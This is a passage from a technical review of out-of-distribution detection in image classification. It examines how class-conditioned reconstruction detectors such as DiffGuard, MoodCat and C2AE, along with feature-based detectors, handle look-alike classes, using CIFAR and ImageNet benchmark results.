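In the most informative test of the label, which Gao and colleagues call an oracle, they kept DiffGuard's generator and scorer but gave every known image its true label and every OOD image a random one. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 89.88% to 98.34%, and FPR95 fell from 52.67% to 7.94%.

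Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that DiffGuard will improve as classifiers become more accurate. But a more accurate classifier would correct only the labels of known images. It would still give cattle the label that fits them best, whereas the oracle labels them "horse" only one time in ten. The test changes the labels of known and OOD images at once, and only the change to the OOD labels is relevant to look-alikes.

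A simple bound separates them in part, because AUROC is a share of ID-OOD pairs. With $n$ known images and $m$ OOD images there are $nm$ pairs. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the known images. Correcting those labels changes the scores of $en$ images, which appear in $enm$ pairs. Even if every one of those pairs goes from wrong to right, AUROC rises by no more than $e$. (This assumes that an image whose label stays the same also keeps its score.)

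Gao and colleagues don't report their classifier's accuracy, but they took the classifier from *OpenOOD*. In the later version of that benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report 95.06% for the same type of network on CIFAR-10, so $e$ is about 4.94%. That gives limits for the two combinations of labels that Gao and colleagues didn't test:

| | OOD images: predicted labels | OOD images: random labels |
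| --- | --- | --- |
| Known images: predicted labels | 89.88% (measured) | at least 93.40% |
| Known images: true labels | at most 94.82% | 98.34% (measured) |

Giving the OOD images random labels adds at least 3.5 points, whichever change comes first. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy varies by about 0.3 points between training runs, which would put this minimum between 3.2 and 3.8. On Tiny ImageNet, where the oracle raises AUROC from 91.88% to 98.52%, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1.7 points.

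FPR95 has no such bound because, as in the two-sheet model, mislabelled known images can push the threshold above every OOD image once they exceed 5% of the known data. If they make up 6%, correcting their labels can lower FPR95 from 100% to 0% while AUROC rises only from 94% to 100%. The real classifier is close to the 5% limit, so most or all of the fall in FPR95 from 52.67% to 7.94% could come from the known images.

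The 3.5 points fit the argument that the classifier's choice of label makes unknown images harder to detect, but on CIFAR-10 they could also have another source. DiffGuard scores an image there by the change in the protected classifier's outputs. Under the oracle, the label agrees with that classifier's prediction for about 95% of known images and about 10% of OOD images. Checking only whether the two agree, without redrawing the image, would give an AUROC of about 92.5%. A random label pulls the classifier's outputs away from its original prediction, so DiffGuard's score may reflect some of this disagreement as well as a conflict between the label and the image.

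The ImageNet results are easier to interpret because they are scored with DISTS, which doesn't use the protected classifier. With classifier-free guidance, the oracle raised AUROC on Species from 65.87% to 97.38%. Zhang and colleagues report 76.18% accuracy for the ImageNet classifier, so correcting known labels could account for up to 23.8 points of the 31.5-point gain, and at least 7.7 must come from the OOD labels. On ImageNet-O, the OOD labels must contribute at least 3.6 points. On the other two datasets, the gain is small enough that correcting known labels could explain all of it.

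The classifier-guided version gained less, from an average of 76.64% to 89.67%, and the bound can't show that any of that gain came from the OOD labels. Gao and colleagues note that the real classifier still guides this version, and may guide it in the wrong direction even when the label is right.

### Likelihoods with and without a label

Labels make much less difference for some detectors that don't redraw the image. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the 512 numbers that a classifier computes for each image just before its final layer. The score is the likelihood of those numbers, and a low likelihood marks the image as OOD. The same model can calculate this likelihood with or without a class label, which allows a direct comparison.

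On near-OOD images, using the label barely changed AUROC when the known data was CIFAR-10 (87.29% to 87.22%) or CIFAR-100 (76.23% to 76.25%). With 200 ImageNet classes, it lowered AUROC from 52.24% to 50.02%. Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small to learn the details of so many classes.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* found a small benefit instead. With features from a vision transformer, a conditional model averaged 96.35% over four OOD datasets, compared with 95.18% for an unconditional one. On ImageNet-O, the near-OOD set, conditioning on the label raised AUROC from 91.41% to 93.15% and lowered FPR95 from 40.15% to 32.80%. With five other networks, the average gain was between 0.4 and 1.3 points.

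Bayes' rule suggests why the effect is small. For features $z$ and a label $c$,

$$\log p(z \mid c) = \log p(z) + \log p(c \mid z) - \log p(c).$$

If all classes are equally common, the last term is the same for every image. The label then contributes only $\log p(c \mid z)$, which measures how well the features support the label. If a cow's features give "horse" a probability of 0.95, this term is $-0.05$, close to its value for a real horse. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the label the classifier derives from $z$ in both training and testing, so $p(c \mid z) = 1$. A perfect model would then rank images identically with and without the label, so the gains must come from the conditional model being easier to fit.

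Without a label, a likelihood still measures how unusual the features are, but a redrawing detector such as MoodCat tests only whether the generator can reproduce the input. Generators can often do that for unknown objects. MoodCat's 26-point drop therefore shows how much a redrawing detector depends on its label, but it is weak evidence of how much a label would help other kinds of detector.

Järve and colleagues got more from the labels by comparing them with each other. Their detector computes the denoising error under each of the classifier's top five labels and accepts an image if one label fits much better than the rest. On near-OOD images it reached 80.93% with the 200 ImageNet classes, far above either likelihood score, and 79.54% with CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it reached 87.67%, slightly below the better of their two likelihood scores. The detector should still fail on cattle if "horse"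 fits them clearly better than the other four labels.

### When the classifier is confident and wrong

One experiment seems to count against the idea that a plausible label hides an unknown object. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) trained a classifier and a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with few truck images, and treated trucks as the OOD class. The diffusion model estimates the joint likelihood of an image and its predicted label, $p(x, y)$. Trucks had low likelihoods, and the classifier was rarely confident in a wrong label. When it was, the likelihood was still much lower than for confident, correct predictions.

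However, Raonić and colleagues kept 10% of the truck images, correctly labelled, so trucks weren't an unknown class and both models had learned something about what a truck looks like. The paper illustrates the confident mistakes with a single truck and doesn't give a detection rate for them.

The label in this experiment also encodes the classifier's uncertainty. Raonić and colleagues add it to the image as a fourth channel of 1,024 pixels. In training, every pixel of that channel has the same value, but at test time they sample each pixel separately from the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives "automobile" 90% and "truck" 10%, about 100 of the pixels carry the label "truck". Mixed labels like this lower the likelihood because the diffusion model was trained only on uniform ones. Cats, which the classifier identified less than 60% of the time, also had low likelihoods, even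 though they were a fully represented class.

When Raonić and colleagues used only the top label, as MoodCat and DiffGuard do, likelihood no longer had a clear relation to accuracy, and the class that the classifier recognised best had the lowest likelihood. House numbers, which are entirely unknown, generally had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The speckled labels removed this reversal, but the two groups still overlapped. They separated well only after Raonić and colleagues restricted the CIFAR-10 images to those the classifier labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping a classifier's uncertainty, but weak evidence about unknown animals that the classifier confidently calls horses.

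The counterfeit prints remain a better counterexample: Atoki and colleagues reached an AUROC of 97.5% on them while always using the better-fitting printer label.

### The test that is missing

None of these experiments varies how well the wrong label fits the image. DiffGuard's oracle replaces the best-fitting label with a random one, which mixes close and distant labels, and DiffGuard reports the average over all OOD classes.

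A direct test would keep the known images and their labels fixed, redraw every cattle image under each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, and report the error for each label. If shared parts explain the false acceptances, the error should be lowest under "horse" or "deer" and much higher under "ship". For an unknown class with no close match, such as lamps, the error should vary less across labels. Scoring the same redrawn images with several measures would show whether a low error comes from the redrawing or from the scorer.

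The test can use the existing C2AE detector, which already computes an error for every image under every label and then discards all but the smallest. If cattle images had roughly the same error under "horse" as under "ship", shared parts would be the wrong explanation, and the generator would probably be copying the image whatever label it received.

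## Benchmarks graded by similarity, including CIFAR-100 splits

Several benchmarks vary how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones, but most published scores come from tests that don't. The usual score for C2AE, MoodCat or DiffGuard is an average over an entire OOD dataset, so a few look-alike classes can barely affect it.

### Averages over whole datasets

Yang and colleagues tested MoodCat on six OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and no extra training images.

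| OOD dataset | Content | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects | 89.88% | 42.32% |
| Places365 | Scenes | 90.16% | 42.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Objects | 90.57% | 40.60% |
| LSUN | Scenes | 90.61% | 43.86% |
| SVHN | House numbers | 92.99% | 37.72% |
| Textures | Textures | 94.15% | 26.12% |

When CIFAR-10 is the known data, MoodCat's AUROC is lowest on CIFAR-100, but only 0.28 points lower than on Places365, a collection of scenes. CIFAR-100 isn't the hardest dataset by FPR95, which is slightly higher on both scene collections. When CIFAR-100 is the known data, AUROC is lowest on CIFAR-10 (85.91%) and between 86.95% and 89.20% on the other five datasets.

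MoodCat's AUROC varies little across the six datasets, while Energy's ranges from 79.65% to 92.08%. Yang and colleagues suggest that MoodCat's scores are steady because it relies on meaning, but its averages would look much the same if it did badly on look-alike classes. For example, if its AUROC were 91.5% on 90 of the CIFAR-100 classes and 75% on the ten look-alikes, the average would be 89.85%, almost exactly the measured score.

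DiffGuard's averages with CIFAR-10 as the known data, 89.88% on CIFAR-100 and 91.88% on Tiny ImageNet, have the same limitation. MoodCat also averages 89.88% on CIFAR-100, and Gao and colleagues report 89.97% there for an ensemble of ordinary classifiers with no generator. On ImageNet, DiffGuard averages 76.64% over four OOD datasets with classifier guidance and 71.00% without it, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space averages 80.83%.

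### Two protocols, two different tests

MoodCat and DiffGuard both scored 89.88%, but under different test protocols, so the match doesn't mean that they are equally good. Yang and colleagues tested MoodCat on SC-OOD, which Yang, Wang and colleagues built after finding CIFAR-10 objects in Tiny ImageNet. Gao and colleagues tested DiffGuard on OpenOOD.

SC-OOD moves overlapping images to the ID side, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of them from Tiny ImageNet for the later version of OpenOOD. In the MoodCat results, the protected classifier is 95.02% accurate on the ID images in the CIFAR-100 test but only 92.54% accurate on those in the Tiny ImageNet test, presumably because moving the overlapping images added harder Tiny ImageNet pictures to the ID side.

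Energy scores 79.65% on CIFAR-100 in the MoodCat paper and 86.19% in the DiffGuard paper, although both papers use a ResNet18 classifier that is probably about 95% accurate. The two networks more likely differ in their confidence on unknown images, which depends on training details that accuracy doesn't capture. Moved images probably don't explain the difference, because the classifier's accuracy is the same in the CIFAR-100 test as in the house-number test.

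MoodCat beats Energy by 10.2 points and DiffGuard beats it by 3.7, but these leads aren't directly comparable. A classifier with unreliable confidence directly hurts Energy's performance but barely affects MoodCat, which uses only the classifier's predicted label. A fair comparison would run MoodCat and DiffGuard on the same images with the same classifier.

### CIFAR-100 in ten groups

The most direct way to grade CIFAR-100 is to divide it by similarity to CIFAR-10. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, did this with GloVe word embeddings. GloVe represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, learned from Wikipedia and news text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The similarity of a CIFAR-100 class $c$ is its largest inner product with the name of any CIFAR-10 class $j$:

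$$s(c) = \max_j \, \langle v_c, v_j \rangle,$$

where $v$ is the embedding of a class name. Tian and colleagues sorted the 100 classes by $s(c)$ and cut the list into ten groups of ten, which they call CIFAR100 Splits. All ten groups come from one dataset, so differences in resolution or image processing should matter little.

They tested classifier-based detectors only. One was an ordinary Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the others were variants of their own method, Geometric ODIN, which adds small layers that make the network's features more sensitive to unusual inputs. The main score is the gap between the classifier's largest raw output and its average output,

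$$U = \max_j l_j - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} l_j = \|f\| \, h.$$

Here $l_j$ is the output for class $j$, and $f$ is the feature vector just before the final layer. The length $\|f\|$ measures how strongly the features respond, and $h$ depends on how much better the direction of $f$ fits the predicted class than it fits the classes on average. A low $U$ flags an image as possibly out-of-distribution.

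| Group, closest first | Average similarity | Examples | Ordinary classifier, AUROC | Geometric ODIN, AUROC | Geometric ODIN, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.96 | cattle, bus, tractor, pickup | 84.02% | 84.58% | 55.28% |
| 2 | 21.99 | bear, camel, rabbit, orchid | 88.52% | 91.96% | 45.38% |
| 3 | 20.18 | lion, bicycle, train, mountain | 88.45% | 91.85% | 44.90% |
| 4 | 17.79 | wolf, shark, forest, boy | 88.59% | 92.65% | 41.06% |
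| 5 | 16.26 | tiger, rocket, whale, girl | 87.52% | 91.94% | 47.24% |
| 6 | 14.64 | skunk, hamster, cup, oak | 89.09% | 93.31% | 36.46% |
| 7 | 12.65 | fox, castle, can, pear | 89.18% | 92.55% | 42.28% |
| 8 | 10.18 | streetcar, seal, bottle, rose | 88.96% | 93.54% | 33.58% |
| 9 | 8.95 | apple, plate, television, ray | 91.13% | 95.06% | 30.80% |
| 10 | 7.50 | lamp, wardrobe, cloud, sunflower | 92.26% | 95.07% | 29.98% |

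The closest group is the hardest. Geometric ODIN accepts 55% of the images in that group, compared with 30% in the most distant group. Reporting only its AUROC on all of CIFAR-100, 92.31%, would hide the lower AUROC of 84.58% on the closest group.

However, AUROC varies by less than two points between the second group and the eighth, then drops by more than seven points in the closest group. For a detector with this pattern, the closest ten classes lower the overall AUROC by only about 0.7 points compared with the second group's level. MoodCat's scores on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the two scene datasets differ by about the same amount.

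On the closest group, where the classes are most alike, scoring by the feature vector's direction alone ($h$) works better than also including its length ($U$). AUROC rises from 84.02% to 86.78% for the ordinary classifier and from 84.58% to 88.16% for Geometric ODIN. One plausible reason is that pictures of cows and horses produce features of about the same length, so length does little to distinguish them.

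Classes with similar names also don't always look similar. The closest group includes "sea", presumably because the word is related to "ship". A fox looks much like a dog, but "fox" is in the seventh group with "castle" and "can". Such misplaced classes make the groups less distinct, which may partly explain why the results vary so little in the middle of the table.

A search found no tests of class-conditioned generators on these splits. Such a test would take little extra work, because anyone who runs MoodCat or DiffGuard on the CIFAR-100 test set already has a score for every image. They could average those scores by group, or by class to get a separate result for cattle.

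### Is a pickup a truck?

Some of the difficulty in the closest group may come from the labels rather than the detectors. The group contains pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class. Krizhevsky's page for the dataset limits that class to big trucks and excludes pickups from both "truck" and "automobile", so the benchmark is consistent in counting pickups as OOD. But many people would not consider it a mistake for a detector to accept a pickup as a truck.

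One such class can explain much of the drop. If a detector couldn't separate pickups from known images at all, its AUROC on them would be 50%. If the other nine classes were as easy as those in the second group, the ordinary classifier would then average 84.67% on the closest group, compared with its measured 84.02%. Geometric ODIN would average 87.76%, still three points above its measured 84.58%. The word similarities also vary more within the closest group than within any other, so a few of its classes are probably much closer to CIFAR-10 than the rest.

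Without scores for individual classes, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from pickups and how much from cattle. The difference matters because cattle are not ambiguous, and nobody who saw a cow clearly would call it a horse.

People don't separate the two CIFAR datasets perfectly either. Their AUROC is about 96%, according to one published estimate. A detector would also score 96% if it performed at chance on eight of the 100 classes and perfectly on the rest. Unclear class boundaries and the low resolution of the images (32 by 32 pixels) probably each account for some of the human errors.

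The masked-image network in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* exceeds the human score on this pair, with an AUROC of 98.30%. People decide whether a pickup is a truck from ordinary usage, but a network can learn from 5,000 training images what the dataset's creators meant by "truck". An AUROC above 96% may therefore partly reflect better knowledge of the dataset's conventions.

### Unknown classes from the same superclass

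CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) randomly chose two classes from each superclass as known and kept the other three as unknown. This gives 40 known classes and 60 unknown ones, and each unknown class shares its superclass with two known classes. If camels and elephants are known, for example, cattle, chimpanzees and kangaroos are unknown.

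AUROC on the 60 unknown classes ranged from 64.15% to 75.54% across ten detection methods and a baseline that uses the classifier's highest probability as its confidence. An ensemble of classifiers scored highest, and the baseline scored 72.16%. None of the methods used a class-conditioned generator to redraw the image.

Similarity only partly explains why these scores are far below 90%. The classifier also has to separate 40 classes with 450 training images each, and the baseline is only 74% accurate on known images. The baseline also detects unrelated images poorly, with an AUROC of 70.69% on textures and 70.50% on scenes, the latter slightly below its score on close relatives.

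A gap between near and far classes appears with better detectors. Outlier exposure, which uses images from another dataset to train the classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar ones, raised AUROC from 70.69% to 97.74% on textures and from 74.91% to 96.12% on house numbers. On unknown classes related to the known ones, it lowered AUROC from 72.16% to 71.07%. The classifier learned from the extra images to recognise pictures unlike the known classes, but not to separate a known class from its relatives.

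Kim and colleagues also found that, for images from unknown classes related to the known ones, the classifiers gave relatively high probabilities to known classes in the same superclass. This supports the argument that an unknown image tends to get a label that suits it. The classifiers also labelled many texture images, which are less closely related to the known classes, as "forest", so a label can be plausible even when the classes don't share a meaning.

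A second version of the benchmark uses larger ImageNet photographs and has 200 known classes. Its near-OOD classes come from the same branches of WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For example, a plunger and a can opener are both hand tools. The baseline's AUROC was 77.51% on these near classes and between 80.67% and 83.27% on three more distant datasets, so similarity lowered it by three to six points.

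Neither hierarchy groups classes by appearance. One CIFAR-100 superclass contains clocks, keyboards, lamps, telephones and televisions, which have a use in common but share few visible parts. If reconstruction-based detectors fail because classes share parts, they should easily tell a lamp from a clock, even though the benchmark counts the two as similar. An average over a superclass combines results for such pairs with results for pairs that do look alike.

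Taking known and unknown classes from one dataset removes a large source of misleading scores. Kim and colleagues found that the usual resized version of LSUN contains artificial noise from poor image processing. One detector had a published AUROC of 98.2% on CIFAR-100 against that version, but it scored 51.76%, close to chance, when they used correctly resized images and 40 known classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for using one dataset, which is that detectors respond more to changes in style than in meaning.

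### Measuring closeness with a classifier

Words and hierarchies ignore how images look, so some tests measure closeness from the images themselves. Confusion log probability, which Winkens and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses an ensemble of classifiers trained on the known and unknown classes together. If $K$ is the set of known classes and $p(k \mid x_i)$ is the ensemble's average probability that unknown image $x_i$ belongs to known class $k$, the measure for $n$ unknown images is

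$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k \in K} p(k \mid x_i)\right).$$

Suppose the ensemble gives cattle images, on average, a total probability of 8% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their CLP is $\log 0.08 \approx -2.5$. If lamp images get 0.1%, their CLP is about $-6.9$. Values closer to zero mean the classes are easier to confuse.

Tian and colleagues object that this measure captures only difficulty and doesn't separate a change of style from a change of meaning. Its ensemble also learned from labelled cattle, an advantage that a detector lacks. Li and colleagues argue that a network trained only on known classes may never learn the features that reveal a new one. Cattle could therefore be easy to tell from horses after training on both, which gives a low CLP, but still be hard to detect as an unknown class.

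In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022) paired each CIFAR-10 class with its closest CIFAR-100 class. They tested detectors that learn a single known class, such as dogs, without finer labels. Two leading detectors, PANDA and CSI, scored roughly 20 points lower on the closest CIFAR-100 class than on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes.

That figure exaggerates the effect of similarity, because Mirzae and colleagues define the closest class as the one with the lowest AUROC. Even if the 100 scores varied around 90% with a standard deviation of five points, for reasons unrelated to meaning, the lowest would be expected to be about 77.5%. The result does show that a detector with a high average can perform very poorly on one class, and Mirzae and colleagues give plausible examples, such as detectors that recognise a car as different from a cat but accept tigers and lions.

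Results for individual pairs avoid this selection. *MOODv2* (2024) reports AUROC for every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, with one class known and the other unknown. The detector used for these results compares a vision transformer's predicted probabilities with those typical of the known class.

| Classes | First known, second unknown | Second known, first unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deer, horse | 66.06% | 85.78% |
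| Dog, horse | 68.19% | 94.45% |
| Cat, dog | 78.07% | 78.99% |
| Automobile, truck | 85.23% | 91.34% |
| Airplane, truck | 66.06% | 97.62% |

Similar classes are often hard to tell apart, but which class is known can matter as much as which two classes are paired. The detector often accepts horses as in-distribution when deer are the known class, yet it flags most deer as OOD when horses are known. A single similarity score for each pair, such as the GloVe inner product, cannot account for this difference. The airplane and truck results are just as asymmetric, even though those classes have less in common, so poor detection doesn't prove that two classes are similar.

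Detectors that reconstruct the image can show the same asymmetry, as in Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues' CT results for the digits 4 and 7. A benchmark for these detectors should therefore report each direction separately. A detector trained on cattle might miss horses much more or much less often than one trained on horses misses cattle.

Researchers can also create images that are close to the training data in appearance but not in meaning. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes such a set for CIFAR-10. It checks the images' meaning with six classifiers and their appearance with FID, which measures the distance between two collections of images in a network's feature space. By this measure, the new images are much closer to the CIFAR-10 training set than images of house numbers are, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100 images are. But FID compares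 whole collections, so it doesn't show whether an individual image shares parts with the class that a detector would reconstruct it as.

### Open-set tests of C2AE and MoodCat

C2AE and MoodCat have both been evaluated on a set of open-set tests that vary in how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, though the tests were not designed for this. In the first, six randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes are known and the other four are unknown. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, four CIFAR-10 classes are known, and the unknown images come from 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes.

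Yang and colleagues retrained MoodCat for these tests and copied the other methods' scores from *Conditional Variational Capsule Network for Open Set Recognition* (2021), which introduced the detector CVAECapOSR. The copied C2AE scores are much lower than those from C2AE's original evaluation, so the table includes both.

| Detector | Six known, four unknown | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
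| C2AE, later comparison | 71.1% | 81.0% | 80.3% |
| C2AE, original evaluation | 89.5% | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| CVAECapOSR | 83.5% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| MoodCat | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.2% |

Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two sets of C2AE scores, and the ranking depends on which set is used. With the later scores, C2AE is the weakest of the three detectors by a wide margin. With the original scores, it equals MoodCat on the first test and beats it by six points on CIFAR+10. Different networks, training or choices of classes could all contribute to the discrepancy. CVAECapOSR has a class-conditioned generator, but Yang and colleagues note that it detects outliers from the compressed code without using the generator, so its scores provide little evidence about redrawing.

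The first test usually includes unknown classes that resemble known ones. CIFAR-10 has three obvious pairs of similar classes: cat and dog, deer and horse, and automobile and truck. A random choice of six known classes splits at least one of these pairs between known and unknown about 90% of the time.

CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 may contain almost no unknown classes that resemble a known one. Kim and colleagues describe an open-set test, from a 2019 paper by Oza and Patel, in which the known classes are CIFAR-10's four non-animal classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and the unknown classes are CIFAR-100's animals. CIFAR-100 has 50 animal classes if people count as animals, which would fit the name CIFAR+50. If the CIFAR+ tests follow this design, the detector only has to tell animals from vehicles, and it cannot mislabel cattle as horses because horse is not a known class.

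Open-set researchers usually grade such tests by openness, which depends only on the number of classes:

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\mathrm{train}}}{N_{\mathrm{test}} + N_{\mathrm{target}}}},$$

where $N_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\mathrm{test}}$ the number at test time, and $N_{\mathrm{target}}$ the number that the system has to recognise. Openness is 13.4% for the first test, 33.3% for CIFAR+10 and 62.9% for CIFAR+50. By this measure the first test should be the easiest, but C2AE does worst on it, by 9.9 points compared with CIFAR+10 in the later scores and by 6.0 in the original ones. The type of unknown class evidently matters more to C2AE than the number.

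Similarity would explain that drop, but the number of known classes also rises from four to six. C2AE tries every known label, so an unknown image gets six chances of a good match instead of four. The classifier also has a harder task, because it may have to separate cats from dogs.

MoodCat's AUROC varies by no more than 0.3 points across the three tests, which is some evidence against a large penalty for look-alikes. However, the first test may have both harder unknown classes and better training for them, and these effects could cancel out. When both deer and horses are known, MoodCat's scorer trains on some subtly wrong labels, whereas a scorer that has seen only vehicles never has to judge a badly drawn animal. Results for individual classes would help to settle this, but Yang and colleagues report only the average.

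### Near-OOD results in 2025 and 2026

Detectors trained only on CIFAR images could still improve a lot on near-OOD data. In 2025 results, Järve and colleagues' best detector did about as well as Energy, a much older method. Both reached an AUROC of about 88% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 80 to 81% with CIFAR-100.

Even these figures overstate how well the detectors handle look-alike classes. Zhang and colleagues give bottles and apples as examples of near-OOD objects, but few classifiers would mistake either for a horse. A near-OOD score of 88% is an average over many classes like these and a few, like cattle, that do resemble horses.

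The scores above 98% come from networks pretrained on large image collections, which may include many of the supposedly unknown classes. Such a network may already have learned to distinguish a cow from a horse. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't test whether a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can detect a cow as out-of-distribution.

Recent benchmarks have moved both toward and away from similar classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* found that scores on two earlier tests had saturated, one because it had few classes and the other because its known and unknown classes were too far apart. Its replacement, ImageNet-X, splits closely related labels, so that dalmatians can be known and Great Pyrenees unknown. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses a fixed set of 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no direct counterpart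 in CIFAR-10, drawn from groups such as flowers, fruit, household items and insects. This avoids arguments about whether pickups overlap with CIFAR-10's truck class, but it also removes animals such as bears and foxes, so a detector can score well without telling similar animals apart, such as a cow and a horse.

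## Design changes tested on similar classes

Since 2023, researchers have changed what detectors compare, what they train on and how many signals they combine. Most of these changes help much more with dissimilar images than with the CIFAR pair. Few of the tests use a class-conditioned generator, so it is often unclear whether a gain would carry over to a detector like MoodCat.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

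A pixel difference weights a change in the grass as much as an equally large change in a horn. Features from a trained network could give the horn more weight. The detector from Yang, Cheng and colleagues tests this idea by reconstructing 720 such features without using labels.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC is 87.54% and its FPR95 is 48.87% when the score is squared error. In the same comparison, DDPM-OOD, a diffusion model that reconstructs pixels, has an AUROC of 82.43% and an FPR95 of 67.38%. The best classifier-based detector reaches an AUROC of 87.13% without reconstructing anything. The real gain over DDPM-OOD may be larger or smaller, because Javid and colleagues list its AUROC as only 61.8% on the same pair.

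The detector can also use cosine similarity as its score, averaged over the five network stages that supply the features. On six datasets of house numbers, scenes and textures, cosine similarity has an average AUROC of 99.34%, compared with 96.93% for squared error. On CIFAR-100 it does worse than squared error, at 85.60%. Choosing the score by its results on dissimilar images would therefore mean using the weaker one for similar classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, AUROC is between 64.58% and 72.86%, depending on the score.

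Cosine similarity also gives an AUROC of 99.88% on Tiny ImageNet, which benchmarks classify as near-OOD. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, DiffPath, which follows an image's path through a diffusion model, similarly scores 99.3% on Tiny ImageNet but 55.4% on CIFAR-100. Both detectors are probably responding to differences in how the images were resized or compressed. An average over the two near-OOD datasets can therefore hide poor performance on CIFAR-100.

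A second way to compare features is to pass both pictures through the protected classifier. Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ*, did this in 2023 with an ordinary autoencoder that takes no label. Let $z$ be the classifier's features for the test image, $\hat z$ its features for the reconstruction, and $\mu_i$ the average features of known class $i$. With higher scores meaning more suspicious, the detector computes

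$$S(x) = \min_i d(z, \mu_i) + \lambda\, d(z, \hat z).$$

The term $d(z, \mu_i)$ measures how far the image is from the nearest known class, and $d(z, \hat z)$ measures how much the reconstruction changed it. One version, READ-MD, works with an existing classifier and uses Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. The other, READ-ED, retrains the classifier and uses Euclidean distance.

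READ-MD does well on average but badly on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, its average FPR95 over nine OOD datasets is 28.5%, compared with 38.3% for Energy, but it accepts 76.5% of CIFAR-100 images, while Energy accepts 50.5%. READ-ED accepts only 44.7% of them, but a similar retrained classifier without reconstruction accepts 45.1%. When CIFAR-100 is the known data, READ-ED accepts 90.5% of CIFAR-10 images, more than any of the three retrained classifiers it was compared with.

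Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results to image complexity, which they measure by how well lossless compression shrinks the images. Simple images, such as house numbers, are easy to reconstruct even if they are OOD. Images more complex than the known ones are hard to reconstruct, as the method requires. OOD images of similar complexity to the known ones, including most of CIFAR-100, have similar reconstruction errors too.

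To correct for this, READ halves the weight of the reconstruction term for any image whose complexity is in the normal range for known images. This makes unusually simple or complex OOD images stand out more. But a photo of a cow in a field is about as complex as one of a horse in a field, so the correction also halves any evidence from the reconstruction that the cow is OOD.

### The encoder matters more than the score

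The 720 features in the layer-wise detector come from a network trained on ImageNet, which has many more animal classes than CIFAR-10. READ's features come from a classifier trained only on the known classes. This difference in training data may partly explain their different results.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* gives a more direct comparison because it applies the same detectors to features from several encoders. The known data is ImageNet, and the table gives AUROC on ImageNet-O, the near-OOD set. None of the three detectors uses labels. The likelihood comes from a diffusion model trained on the features. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to similar training images, and the residual score measures how much of the features falls outside the main directions of variation in the known data.

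| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | 66.40% | 68.64% | 69.60% |
| DINO | 79.80% | 81.55% | 81.98% |
| DINOv2 | 85.97% | 86.67% | 83.23% |
| ViT, trained with labels | 91.41% | 88.86% | 88.23% |

Changing the encoder while keeping the detector fixed shifts AUROC by 19 to 25 points, compared with less than four points for changing the detector while keeping the encoder fixed.

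Even with the predicted label added, the likelihood reaches an AUROC of 93.15% on the ViT features, only slightly better than a Mahalanobis detector's 92.81%, though the likelihood's FPR95 is about four points lower. The advantage also depends on the encoder. With features from BiT, a convolutional network, the conditional likelihood averages 82.83% over four OOD datasets, while a detector that combines the residual with the classifier's outputs reaches 90.91%.

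The ViT encoder was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 labelled classes and probably includes many of ImageNet-O's supposedly unknown objects, correctly labelled. The figures are also dated, since DINOv2, the newest encoder in the table, and the masked-image network that did so well on the CIFAR pair are both from 2023.

A broad encoder can still lack the features a particular task needs. The same work used microscope images of healthy tissue as the known data and images of tumours as OOD. The likelihood detector had an AUROC of 89.38% with an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 61.29% with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. It is therefore better to choose an encoder whose training data required it to learn the kind of difference that matters for the task, such as the shape of an animal's head.

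The simplest way to apply this result to a redrawing detector is to compare the original and redrawn images with a stronger encoder. A general similarity measure may not be enough, since LPIPS and DISTS both did far worse in MoodCat's tests than a scorer trained to recognise mismatches. Training that scorer on features from a large encoder might work better, but none of these experiments tried it.

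### Training on harder examples

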